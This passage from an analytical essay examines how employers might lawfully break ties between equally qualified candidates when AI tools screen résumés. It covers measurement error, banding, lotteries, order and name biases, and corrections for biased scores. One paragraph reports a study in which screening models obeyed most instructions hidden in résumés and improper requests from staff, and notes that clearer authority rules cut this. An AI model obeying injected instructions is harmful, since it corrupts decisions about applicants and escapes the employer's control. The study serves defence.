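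There is also a moral argument for this test. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), a loan applicant who learns that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan may have grounds to question whether the refusal was fair. A rejected job applicant could make the same complaint. If equally accurate models split almost evenly over which of two candidates is better, the employer can offer little justification for choosing either one over the other.

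But someone still has to choose ε, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* notes that the right value depends on the application. A vendor that accepts models up to five percentage points less accurate will find more disagreement, and so more ties, than one that accepts only half a point. The employer must also decide how even the split has to be to count as a tie. The test's results can still be intransitive. If three models rank three candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A.

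Agreement among models can also mislead. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 qualified applicants, all equally good if one counts only how many qualified people get in. A set of equally accurate models will recover only some of these selections, partly because the models all learn from the same kind of data. If those data make certain qualified people look risky, every model may rank them low. In a healthcare case study, Jain and colleagues found that the models' selections did not represent the full range of equally good ones. An even split among models is therefore reasonable evidence of a tie, but agreement among all of them is weaker evidence that one person is better.

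### How much résumé scores move

All the tests based on error depend on measuring the right kind of error. *A Clarifying Note on Differences* (Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg, 2000) observes that users of banding have to choose a type of reliability, such as consistency across a test's questions or across repeat sittings by the same person. An AI tool adds more choices, because its score may change when the employer runs it again, rewords the prompt, submits the CV in another format or moves to a new version of the model.

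Ul Haq and colleagues measured the first of these. They ran 572 CVs for 11 jobs through each of four systems seven times without changing anything. Two were general-purpose language models from OpenAI, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and two were decision models, JEV and Laya. The second column of the table shows how far a CV's score typically varied between runs. The third gives the result of the banding formula with that figure in place of the standard error of measurement. The last shows how many of the top five candidates for each job, ranked by average score across all seven runs, were missing from the top five in a single run.

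| Model | Variation between runs (standard deviation, out of 100) | Band implied by that variation | Top-five candidates missing from a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 | 11.4 | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 | 4.0 | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.50 | 1.4 | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0% |

With GPT-6 Luna, a shortlist of five from one run would leave out, on average, between one and two of the people who belonged on it. Averaging seven runs would reduce this error and narrow the band within which an employer might treat candidates as equal from 11.4 points to about 4.3. At the price Ul Haq and colleagues paid, seven runs of 1,000 CVs would cost less than six dollars. Because an employer could resolve such a tie so cheaply, the tie is a poor reason for a group preference.

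Other experiments found smaller changes between runs. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, scores changed by less than one point on average. But those scores were whole numbers on a short scale, so even a one-point change could move a candidate past many others.

Presentation matters more, at least for small models. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's résumé in five ways, including a wordier version, one with paragraphs instead of bullet points, one in an AI-polished style, and one imitating the errors software makes when extracting text from a document. An automatic check removed versions that altered the candidate's skills or experience.

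The researchers scored every résumé separately and then compared pairs of candidates. When they changed the presentation, between 28.5% and 45.6% of the comparisons came out differently, depending on the model. Some of these changes were between a tie and a win, so not all were full reversals. Llama-3.1-8B, which was best at recognising the stronger candidate, still changed its result in 29.6% of comparisons. Running the same file again would not reveal these differences. All the models were small and freely available, and the leading models of late 2026 may well be more consistent.

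Prompt format also made a difference. When Chen and Xiao switched Llama-3.1-8B from a plain prompt to the chat format it was trained on, the share of pairs in which it scored the stronger candidate higher rose from 62% to 78%. Rewording may have less effect on larger models. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tried three versions of its prompts on nine models, most of them much larger than Llama-3.1-8B, and got similar overall results. But individual candidates' results can change even when the averages are similar.

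The evidence is thinner for a change of version. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) reports that three language models, including GPT-5.1 and its successor GPT-5.2, did not all reach the same final judgement on 39% of résumés. GPT-5.1 gave the highest scores. If a new version only adds two points to everyone's score, the ranking and the ties stay the same, and the employer only has to move any fixed cut-off. Webster's *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) draws on this distinction between stable scores and a stable order. The tie-break depends on the order, particularly among people near the cut-off. The 39% figure does not show how far the order changed, or that the three models were equally accurate, so it does not prove that the candidates they disagreed about were tied.

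An employer could instead ask a language model whether two candidates are equal. Castleman and colleagues tested this with pairs of résumés that had the same relevant qualifications but differed in wording and in signs of race or sex, so the right answer was to choose neither. GPT-5 chose neither in 98% of pairs for software engineering jobs, but in only 84% for nursing jobs. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, chose neither in 18% of the software pairs and picked a candidate arbitrarily in the rest.

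The models also reported ties that did not exist. Llama-3.3-70B abstained in 96% of the equal software pairs, but also in 26% of the unequal ones. When candidates differed by a single qualification, GPT-5 picked the better one in 83% to 90% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. Most of its mistakes across all the unequal pairs were false ties. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The results still suggest that an employer should test a model on pairs with known answers before trusting it to declare a tie.

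Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that language models asked to choose between two résumés often gave different answers depending on which came first. Presenting each pair in both orders would at least show when the choice depended on order.

### Whether the score measures merit for the job

Repeating a measurement shows how much random error it has, but not whether it measures the right thing. Of the four systems that Ul Haq and colleagues tested, Laya gave the most repeatable scores, and under the banding formula every difference between its scores would count. But it could barely distinguish suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. On a separate set of CVs already labelled for suitability, Laya had a 52% chance of scoring a suitable CV above an unsuitable one, compared with 50% for guessing and 63% to 65% for the other three systems.

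Adding one line to a CV, such as a name, also changed Laya's shortlists, an instability that repeated runs on the same CVs could not show. Depending on the line, between 12% and 24% of the original top-five candidates dropped off. This happened even with white and male names, so a large part of the effect came from changing the text at all.

A poor tool can produce ties as easily as false differences. Webster tested eight widely used AI platforms and found that several that seemed unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. If a tool gives nearly everyone the same score, men and women will get about the same scores, and an employer will find many ties even though the candidates may differ greatly in their ability to do the job.

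Even a good test only partly predicts job performance. Aguinis and colleagues put the typical correlation between selection tests and job performance at between 0.20 and 0.50, where 1 is perfect prediction. On the test with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.90, a candidate five points ahead had an 86% chance of being truly better at what the test measures. The same candidate's chance of doing the job better is only about 54% if the test's correlation with performance is 0.30, and about 58% if it is 0.50.

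Aguinis and colleagues therefore proposed a band based on performance. The employer works out how large a difference in measured job performance could be due to error, then finds the range of test scores that predicts a difference of that size. They illustrated it with published figures for a structured interview scored up to 5. Everyone who scored 4.19 or more fell into the top band, which was 0.81 points wide. The standard formula, with the same multiplier of 1.00, gives a band about 0.29 points wide.

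This is closer to what section 159 requires, since merit under the Act means suitability for the post rather than skill at a test. But it can count almost everyone as equal. For a five-point test with a correlation of 0.20 and an unreliable measure of performance, Aguinis and colleagues calculated a band of 4.47 points, which covers practically every possible score. A tribunal would be unlikely to accept that all the applicants were as qualified as each other because the employer had chosen a test that predicted performance so poorly. The employer would do better to gather more evidence about the candidates, as the Judicial Appointments Commission does when it interviews tied candidates again.

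Castleman and colleagues define equal qualification without using scores. Two candidates are equally qualified if they have exactly the same job-relevant attributes. This definition works well for building test cases but would rarely apply to real applicants. Under it, the health club in the government's guidance could not have treated its two applicants, a new graduate and an experienced worker, as equal. Castleman and colleagues describe identical qualifications as sufficient for equality but not necessary.

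For the trainee post, measurement error covers the chance that the uncoached applicant had a bad day or misread a question, but not the effect of coaching. If both applicants sat the test 20 times and the coached one averaged six points more, the employer could be confident that the gap was real and still not know whether it came from better reasoning or from familiarity with the format. Any points gained through familiarity are a systematic error. A wider band is the wrong remedy because it would also treat people as equal when the test had fairly measured a gap between them.

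## Writing the tie-break as a selection rule

Once an employer has decided how large a score difference it can justify ignoring, it can write the tie-break as a procedure. Most of the procedure is ordinary ranking, which software can do. Protected characteristics matter only if candidates who count as equally qualified are competing for the last places.

### The procedure

Before applications open, the employer fixes its criteria, the number of places, the version of the scoring tool and the width of the equal-merit zone. It also files its evidence on which groups are under-represented. The selection then runs as follows:

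1. Score every candidate without using protected characteristics.
2. Sort the scores and find the cut-off. With 100 places, this is the score of the 100th candidate.
3. Form the equal-merit zone around the cut-off. Select everyone above the zone and reject everyone below it.
4. Check that the evidence of under-representation is on file and covers this kind of post.
5. Flag the candidates in the zone who belong to an under-represented group.
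6. Pass the zone to a decision-maker, who considers each candidate and decides whether to use the preference, since the law does not allow an automatic one.
7. Log the scores, the zone, the evidence, the decision and the reasons.

The procedure can end early. If there is room for everyone in the zone, the employer can select them all. If all the candidates in the zone are flagged, or none are, the preference cannot separate them, and the employer needs a further assessment or a lottery.

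An employer has to gather the evidence before it sees the scores. Otherwise, it could see who was in the zone and then find a group that favoured the person it wanted. The Judicial Appointments Commission avoids this by publishing its data first. The Commission relies on what candidates declare about themselves for the fifth step, so it may be unable to prefer someone who leaves the diversity questions blank.

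The log should record the score and the preference separately. Roy and colleagues recommend this for any authorised exception in AI screening, because waiving a requirement changes the decision without showing that the candidate meets it. If a program broke a tie by raising someone's score from 79 to 80, a later reviewer could not tell whether the extra point came from the preference or from better performance.

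Keeping the preference out of a language model's prompt is also safer. Roy and colleagues tested whether models that screen résumés would follow instructions from people with no authority to change the rules. Without safeguards, the models followed about 65% of improper requests from staff and about 96% of instructions hidden in résumés. Stating who may authorise what, and marking off the untrusted text, cut these figures to 1% and below 6% respectively. A short conventional program can find a cut-off and flag candidates just by sorting and matching, without reading any requests.

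### Merit first, representation second

The same rule can be written as two optimisation problems solved in order. Let m(i) be the merit score of candidate i, and let S be any set of candidates that fills the available places:

First, choose S to make the sum of m(i) as large as possible.

Then, among the sets that reach this maximum, choose the one with the most under-represented candidates.

Mathematicians call this a lexicographic rule, after the way a dictionary compares the second letters of two words only if the first letters match.

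Suppose three men with scores of 92, 88 and 81 and two women with scores of 81 and 79 compete for three places. The highest possible total is 261, and two sets of candidates reach it. Both include the men on 92 and 88, and the third member is either the man or the woman on 81. The second step selects the set with the woman. It cannot select the woman on 79, because including her would lower the total.

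This always gives the same result as breaking an exact tie. Any set with the highest total must include everyone above the cut-off, since swapping one of them for a lower scorer would reduce the total. These sets can differ only in which candidates on the cut-off score fill the last places.

Zehlike and colleagues reverse this order and put their quota before merit. If the quota were two women out of three, their algorithm would select the candidates on 92, 81 and 79, rejecting the man on 88 in favour of the woman on 79. They suggest the method could implement a positive action policy, but section 159 would not permit that result.

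With whole-number scores, a programmer can combine the two steps by adding half a point to each under-represented candidate's score and sorting once. An under-represented candidate who scored 81 then has 81.5, which beats 81 but not 82. A bonus of more than one point would go beyond breaking ties, because it could place an under-represented candidate above someone who scored higher.

### Why a tolerance works like a bonus

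An employer may instead treat scores as equal if they are within a tolerance of e points. If it always prefers women within that tolerance, a woman who scores x beats a man who scores y whenever:

y − x ≤ e

This is the same as:

x + e ≥ y

The employer would get the same result by adding e points to the woman's score and then letting her win any tie. At the cut-off, a five-point tolerance therefore acts like a bonus of up to five points. A woman two points behind needs only two of the five, and a woman who would have been selected anyway needs none.

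How the employer draws the zone also matters. If the zone extends five points on either side of the cut-off, the preference can put a candidate at the bottom of the zone ahead of one at the top who scored ten points higher.

A tolerance can still be lawful. But an employer that adopts a five-point tolerance needs evidence about the test to explain why its rule differs from giving women five extra points, which few employers would do openly.

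### An example with 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places. Their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the tool rounds them to whole numbers. An under-represented group makes up 20% of the applicants and has the same spread of scores as everyone else.

The top 10% starts about 12.8 points above the average, where roughly 18 people share each score. If 91 applicants score above the cut-off, the 18 people on it compete for the last nine places. On average, 3.6 of them belong to the under-represented group. A lottery would select half of those 3.6 and a preference would select all of them, so the preference adds about 1.8 people from the group per 100 places.

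When there are enough places in the zone for everyone in the group, the gain over a lottery is:

extra people = n × u × (1 − s)

Here n is the number of people in the zone, u is the group's share of them, and s is the share of the zone that the employer selects. In the example, the gain is 18 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.8. It would be about 2.9 if there were places for only 20% of the zone, and close to zero if there were places for nearly everyone. The gain averages 1.4 across all the positions where the last place could fall.

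Finer rounding shrinks the zone and the gain with it:

| Scores rounded to | People on each score near the cut-off | Average gain over a lottery, per 100 places |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 5 points | 88 | 7 |
| Whole number | 18 | 1.4 |
| One decimal place | 1.8 | 0.14 |
| Two decimal places | 0.18 | 0.014 |

With scores to one decimal place, the preference would place one extra person in about every seven exercises of this size, and with two decimal places, one in about every 70. An exact tie-break on a finely graded learned score therefore has almost no effect.

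A tolerance has a much larger effect. The next table assumes unrounded scores and an employer that uses the preference whenever the tolerance allows.

| Tolerance in points | Under-represented people among the 100 selected | Fall in the average score of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 23 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 29 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 36 | 0.4 |
| 8.8 | 51 | 1.4 |

The last row uses the measurement-error band for a test with a reliability of 0.90. With a band that wide, a group that makes up a fifth of the applicants gets half the places.

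The right-hand column supports the case for a generous tolerance, because even the widest lowers the average score by only 1.4 points. But about 31 people lose places they would have won on score, some of them to candidates more than eight points behind. The test in section 159 is whether one candidate is as qualified as another, so a small fall in the average does not rebut a complaint from any of those 31.

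Weerts and colleagues suggested a tolerance of 0.05. If scores from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.10, that tolerance corresponds to the five-point row, where the group's share rises from 20% to 36%. If the standard deviation is 0.20, it corresponds to only 2.5 points in the example, and the group gets about 28 places.

### Reject option classification

Weerts and colleagues based their suggestion on reject option classification, a method that Kamiran, Karim and Zhang proposed in 2012. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of summaries of bias-reduction methods, explains that this method changes a model's decisions in a band around the decision boundary, where the model is least certain. Everyone in the band from the disadvantaged group gets the favourable outcome, and everyone else in the band gets the unfavourable one.

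This method resembles a tie-break, but it does not keep the number of places fixed. Suppose the employer in the example uses a band of five points on either side of the cut-off. About 37 applicants score above the band. Within the band, the method accepts all of the roughly 36 people from the under-represented group and rejects about 144 others, including 50 who would have won a place on score. It fills only 73 of the 100 places. Under the seven-step procedure, the employer would give the remaining 27 places to other candidates in the zone.

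The width of the band can also depend on a fairness target rather than on merit. AIF360, an open-source toolkit of fairness methods, includes a version that searches for a boundary and a band width that satisfy a chosen fairness measure. By default, it aims to bring the two groups' selection rates within five percentage points of each other. The further apart the rates start, the wider the band may have to be. An employer using these settings would be basing the number of people it calls equally qualified on the number it needs to favour to meet the target.

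### Lotteries within the zone

A lottery uses the same zone without preferring any group. The Swiss National Science Foundation has used one to award research grants. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) sets out the foundation's rule as an algorithm. The funder estimates each proposal's quality and puts an interval around the estimate to show its uncertainty. It then sets a provisional funding line at the estimate for the lowest-ranked proposal it can afford. It funds proposals whose intervals lie wholly above the line, rejects those wholly below, and draws lots among the rest.

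This avoids the problem that two candidates can both be equal to a third but not to each other. Any two intervals that contain the funding line must overlap, so the rule never puts two clearly distinguishable proposals in the same draw.

In the example with 1,000 applicants, if each score had an interval of 4.4 points on either side, about 43 people would get places outright and 157 would draw lots for the other 57, each with a 36% chance. If the employer preferred the under-represented group, the 31 or so members among the 157 would all get places, and the others' chance would fall to about 21%.

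Other funders, including the British Academy, draw lots among all proposals above a quality threshold. Goldberg and colleagues object that a proposal can then lose to one that is clearly worse. Cheshire Police's recruitment had the same flaw, since a candidate could lose to someone clearly weaker.

They also prove that a funder with a complete and correct probability model of its scores never needs a lottery to get the best expected result, because some fixed choice always does at least as well. A lottery can still protect against the worst case when the funder does not trust its model.

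If a zone has hard edges, a small change in score can greatly change an applicant's chance of selection. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) describes a case in which an extra point on one review moves a proposal into the draw and raises its chance from zero to one in three. The researchers also tested real reviews from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss funder, and found that a one-point change in one review could alter an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

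Their alternative is a lottery in which the chance of selection rises steadily with the score, from zero for weak candidates to certainty for strong ones. In one example with two places, four candidates have chances of 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. A strict group preference cannot be this smooth because, if there are enough places, a flagged candidate at the bottom of the zone is certain to get in, while one just below it has no chance.

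### What happens when nobody sets a rule

Hiring tools usually break ties even when the employer has written no rule for them. Ranking software has to list equal scores in some order, such as by date of application, and a language model told to choose one of two candidates will usually choose one. In several recent audits, researchers tested what determines the model's choice by giving models the same or closely matched CVs and changing the name, other signs of identity or the order of the CVs.

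In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so differences between the CVs could not favour either sex overall. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. A tie-break that always favoured the woman would have chosen her every time, 50 percentage points above an even split. The models chose her 6.9 points above an even split, about a seventh of that effect.

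The models also favoured women more strongly in professions with a higher share of women. Carpentry was the only one of the 70 occupations in which the preference was not statistically significant. A lawful tie-break would do the reverse, since it can favour women only where they are under-represented or at a disadvantage. An employer that adopted the models' choices could not rely on section 159, because nobody had checked for under-representation or decided to use the preference.

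In other audits, most models also favoured women, but by very different amounts. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often 13 models accepted men and women. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, favoured men. Ten of the other 12 favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points, and two showed no gap. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), set in Japan, reports that five models gave identical résumés slightly higher scores on average under women's names, although the difference for Llama 3.3 70B was not statistically significant.

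When a tool scores people one at a time, an effect like this can hide ties. Two equally qualified applicants get different scores because of their names, so the software detects no tie and the employer sees none. At the cut-off, the name has the same effect as a small bonus added to one applicant's score.

The direction of a model's bias can reverse when it is asked a different question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each with male and female versions that had the same work history, education and skills. The male version got the higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether the model played a recruiter or a senior human resources expert. Part of this gap arose because the researchers had described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up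 with identical wording, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. An employer therefore cannot assume that a model favouring women on a shortlist also favours them on pay.

A résumé can still signal identity after the name is removed. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested anonymised résumés with subtle cultural markers. When models compared candidates directly, résumés with markers of a Chinese man had an average rank of 1.32, while those with Indian markers averaged about 6.6.

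### Order of presentation

The order in which a model sees candidates often affects its choice more than their identity does. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tested three small models that are now dated. The models tended to choose the first of two strong candidates and the second of two weak ones. When GPT-4o-mini compared a man with a woman, it chose the candidate in the position it favoured 92.8% of the time, almost the same as the 93.6% when both candidates were of the same sex.

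Models differ in which position they favour. Most of the models Rozado tested favoured the first candidate, but the four that Roy and colleagues tested favoured the last. When one résumé was stronger, these four chose it much more often if it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first.

Researchers disagree about what these order effects mean. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a paper on the preferences of AI systems, interprets them as a model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. If a model always picks the first option, averaging its answers from both orders gives a 50–50 split, and the paper reports that this averaging predicts the model's other choices better. On that reading, order decides only genuine ties and does little to undermine selection on merit.

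Yin and colleagues show that this is not always so. They call a preference robust if it survives a change of order and fragile if a change of order can reverse it. To tell a fragile preference from indifference, they repeated the comparisons with more randomness in the models' answers. In one case, a model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other, although its answer had depended on order at the normal setting. The results from Roy and colleagues support this, since their résumés differed in qualifications. An answer that changes with the order therefore does not prove that two candidates are equally good.

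Even breaking ties by list order can be unfair if the order is not random. If an employer's system lists applicants alphabetically, a model that favours whoever is listed first will favour applicants whose surnames come early in the alphabet. Surnames differ between ethnic groups, so this could put one group at a disadvantage without anyone intending it.

### Letting the model report a tie

Many of these audits forced the models to choose between candidates. In *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), nine open models compared résumés that differed only in a short section of additional information, which either hinted at the candidate's background or was missing. When the models couldn't declare a tie, they overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first, and the selection-rate ratio relative to the Anglo versions was 0.39, where 1 would mean equal rates. When ties were allowed, seven of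 the nine models declared one in at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious because it came from the test's format rather than a settled preference for one group. That is reasonable when auditing a model's attitudes. But if an employer's own software forbids ties, it makes the same kind of forced choice between real applicants, and the results affect them whatever the cause.

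*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports better results for the newest models. It tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on applications for jobs, loans and emergency care that were identical apart from the name. When the models could rank candidates as equal, they did so in every comparison of identical applications. None of the 36 planned tests for racial differences found a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests.

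This is good evidence that current models need not favour a race when applications match exactly. However, the models recognised most of these comparisons as fairness tests, and real applicants rarely submit identical text. When the researchers varied the quality of the applications, the models no longer declared ties across the whole group, and the first-listed candidate gained about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four. That was about twice the largest demographic effect on the same measure, although the difference was not statistically significant.

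An employer can act on these results without a perfect model by hiding names and letting the model report ties. The labels that replace names also need care. Rozado found that when every man was "Candidate A" and every woman "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time, but alternating the labels produced equal results for the two sexes. The employer then has to check the software that receives the model's answers, because a program that turns ties into a numbered list will break them before a decision-maker sees them.

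## Correcting the score or the model before comparing candidates

A tie-break does not correct scores that are too high or too low for a whole group. Suppose a screening tool scores women three points too low. A woman who scores 77 is then as good as a man who scores 80, but an exact tie-break doesn't apply to them because their scores differ. If a woman and a man both score 80, she is the better candidate by three points, but the employer sees a tie and may toss a coin. If the employer instead chooses her under section 159, it treats her selection as a preference even though she should have got the job on merit.

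The earlier example had 1,000 applicants for 100 places, with an under-represented group making up 20% of applicants. If the score rates members of that group three points too low, they get about 13 places instead of 20. A tie-break that applies when whole-number scores are equal restores only about one of the seven lost places.

A three-point tolerance would give back all seven, because it has almost the same effect as adding three points to the group's scores. But an employer using the tolerance has to show that candidates three points apart are equally qualified and that the group is under-represented or disadvantaged. To add the points instead, the employer has to show that the group's scores are three points too low.

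### How a score comes to understate a group

St George's Hospital Medical School in London once used a program with an error of this size. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that the school's vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, studied how staff screened applications and wrote a program to imitate them. In 1979 its gradings matched theirs 90% to 95% of the time, and by 1982 it was screening all initial applications. The Commission for Racial Equality later found that the program deducted an average of three points from women and could deduct 15 for a non-European name alone. This may have denied interviews to as many as 60 applicants a year. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, the school accepted that the allegations were proven.

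The program had copied its bias from the staff. Comparing St George's student numbers with those of other schools would not have exposed this bias, because St George's looked better than most. *A Blot on the Profession* (1998), the AI Incident Database's medical editorial on the case, notes that 12% of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School.

Franglen wrote rules by hand, but a learned score can pick up the same kind of bias from past decisions. The best-known hiring case is Amazon's. Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) reported that a team at the company had been building programs since 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The programs looked for patterns in ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015 it was clear they were not rating candidates for technical jobs in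 a gender-neutral way, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). They marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Amazon made the programs treat such terms as neutral, but Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* reports that the company gave up the project by early 2017 because it could not rule out other forms of discrimination.

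The usual explanation for why Amazon's hiring tool penalized words like "women's" is that the company's past hiring was biased. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) offers another explanation: even when past decisions were fair, a model may use such words as a substitute for job-relevant information that it lacks and that is correlated with gender. Dastin's report, which relied on five unnamed people, does not settle which explanation is right.

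A poor choice of outcome to predict can also bias a score. An employer might train a model to predict how long people will stay, but length of stay doesn't show how well they do the job. *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (2024) points out that such a model may give women lower scores if women have left sooner in the past.

A model may also be less accurate for one group. Training usually minimises the total number of errors, so a simple model may fit the majority's records well and a minority's badly. It then tends to give similar middling scores to strong and weak members of the minority. A strong candidate from the minority can therefore tie with a middling candidate, even if the group's average score is correct. Adding the same number of points to everyone in the group would not fix this.

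Bias in hiring can produce a score that favours the group it disadvantaged. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a manager who holds Black applicants to a higher standard, and a model trained on the productivity of the people hired. The few Black applicants who were hired had to be unusually strong in ways the data do not capture, so the model overestimates other Black applicants who look similar on paper. A model trained on the manager's decisions would be more likely to copy the bias. An employer needs to know which outcome its vendor trained the model to predict before deciding which group to correct for.

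Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested models on applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. The firm's recruiters had given 9.4% of interviews to Black or Hispanic applicants. A conventional model, trained to predict whom the firm would hire if it interviewed them, would have given those groups only 4.2%, but an estimated 32% of the people it chose would have been hired, compared with 10% of those the recruiters chose.

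The researchers also built a model that raises an applicant's score when its prediction is less certain. Between two applicants with the same predicted chance of being hired, it ranks the one with the less certain prediction higher, so that the firm can learn from the result. This is also a tie-break, but it doesn't have to use race or sex. The model gave 24.3% of interviews to Black or Hispanic applicants, with an estimated hiring rate of 27%, and a version without data on race or sex still increased their share. These hiring rates measure the firm's own choices, so they would include any bias in its interviews.

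### How much bias a model inherits

Inherited bias is hard to measure in real hiring data because nobody knows the applicants' true merit. Isley and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a known bias. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions staff had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as correct. They raised the men's scores and lowered the women's by a chosen average amount, and trained models on the altered scores.

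The models received the text of the applications but no separate entry for gender. Leaving out that entry made little difference because, given the applications of a randomly chosen man and woman, a model could identify which was which 99.6% of the time. The researchers estimated that a model would reproduce about 91% of the gap they had added, so a three-point penalty in past scores would become about 2.7 points in the new ones.

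As the penalty grew, women's share of the top 20% fell sharply. When men gained 2.5 points on average and women lost 2.5, almost no women remained. The average original score of the people selected also fell, because weaker men had replaced stronger women.

Isley and colleagues then tried several corrections. Removing names, pronouns and other signs of gender reduced the accuracy of guessing gender only to 81.3%, so the models could still reproduce the penalty. The most successful correction was to train the models on assessments of each application against 396 criteria, such as past grades and work experience. The researchers drew up the criteria with the admissions staff and had a language model make the assessments. The resulting models showed almost no bias when the researchers swapped the signs of gender in an application. They also selected the most women and the applicants with the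 highest original scores, whatever the size of the penalty.

An employer could adopt this method without using anyone's sex or race in the score, but it can still give the wrong weight to a legitimate criterion. When the researchers added a bias towards people who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, the gender-swapping test did not detect it, and the quality of those selected fell as the bias grew.

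### Whether a correction is positive action

Weerts and colleagues (2024) argue that correcting a biased score is usually a way to avoid discrimination rather than positive action, so the tie-break's limits need not apply. They call the opposite view a "neutrality fallacy" because it treats the existing system as neutral and any change to it as a favour to one group. They identify the fallacy in assumptions about the training data, the model and how an organisation uses its predictions.

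The paper argues that if a recruiter's prejudiced assessment is discriminatory, a model that reproduces it discriminates too. On this view, leaving the data uncorrected gives men an unfair advantage, so correcting it restores equal treatment, even though the developer has to consider gender to do so. The paper also notes that some legal scholars read a UK Supreme Court ruling to mean that unconscious bias can amount to direct discrimination.

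They reason similarly about accuracy. If a model makes more mistakes about one group, a developer can give that group's records more weight in training. This may improve predictions for that group without making them worse for anyone else, in which case nobody has been treated less favourably. Their legal example is Breeze, a dating app that asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute decided that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act.

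Even accurate predictions do not determine what an organisation should do with them. Austria's employment service gave less support to jobseekers with the worst predicted prospects, while Sweden uses similar predictions to give such people more. Weerts and colleagues accept that a policy of explicitly preferring one group can still be positive action.

The St George's case strongly supports the argument about data. If the rule that deducted 15 points for a non-European name had been deleted, some applicants with European names would have lost an interview. But it would be odd to call that correction a preference for applicants with non-European names, or to allow it only when two people had tied.

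The argument is weaker for a flat addition to women's scores. Weerts and colleagues think that directly raising a score because of a protected characteristic would almost certainly breach equal treatment, even if it made the scores more accurate, unless the characteristic had a causal connection with the outcome. They cite an EU ruling that insurers could not use sex as a stand-in for life expectancy or driving behaviour. They recommend training on a better outcome, collecting different data or modelling the measurement error explicitly. Finding and removing the source of the three-point bias would therefore be safer than adding three points to every woman's score.

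### What the data cannot show

Weerts and colleagues concede that the data alone cannot show whether a gap comes from faulty measurement or from a real difference caused by unequal opportunities. This is a serious problem for their argument, because an employer may not know whether it is correcting a score or overriding it.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) describes a form of bias in which an assessor marks some qualified members of one group as unqualified, but never the reverse. If the records show 40 of 100 women as qualified, the assessor may have missed ten others or none. The records would look the same either way, and collecting more from the same assessor would not show which is true. A correction that assumes ten were missed would recover ten qualified women in the first case, but in the second it would give ten unqualified women a better chance than qualified men.

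The gap may also have more than one cause. If one point of a three-point gap is bias and the other two are a real difference, a woman who scores 77 should have scored 78. Adding three points would put her level with a man on 80, who is better qualified. One of those points corrects an error, but the other two are a group preference that section 159 would not allow.

Some methods assume that bias is the same for everyone in a group. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) explains that, under this assumption, scores rank people more accurately within each group than across groups, and knowing someone's group is enough to reduce the bias. The paper describes the assumption as attractive but too simple. If bias took six points from half the women and none from the other half, the average loss would be three points. Adding three points to every woman's score would leave the first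 half underrated and make the second half overrated.

Isley and colleagues found that correcting a model for apparent bias can make it less fair. Before they added any bias, their text-based model scored the female version of an application about 0.64 points higher than the male version. This looked like bias against men, but they found no significant gender gap in the staff's scores after allowing for the 396 criteria. Averaging the predictions for the two versions removed the apparent bias but unfairly penalised women.

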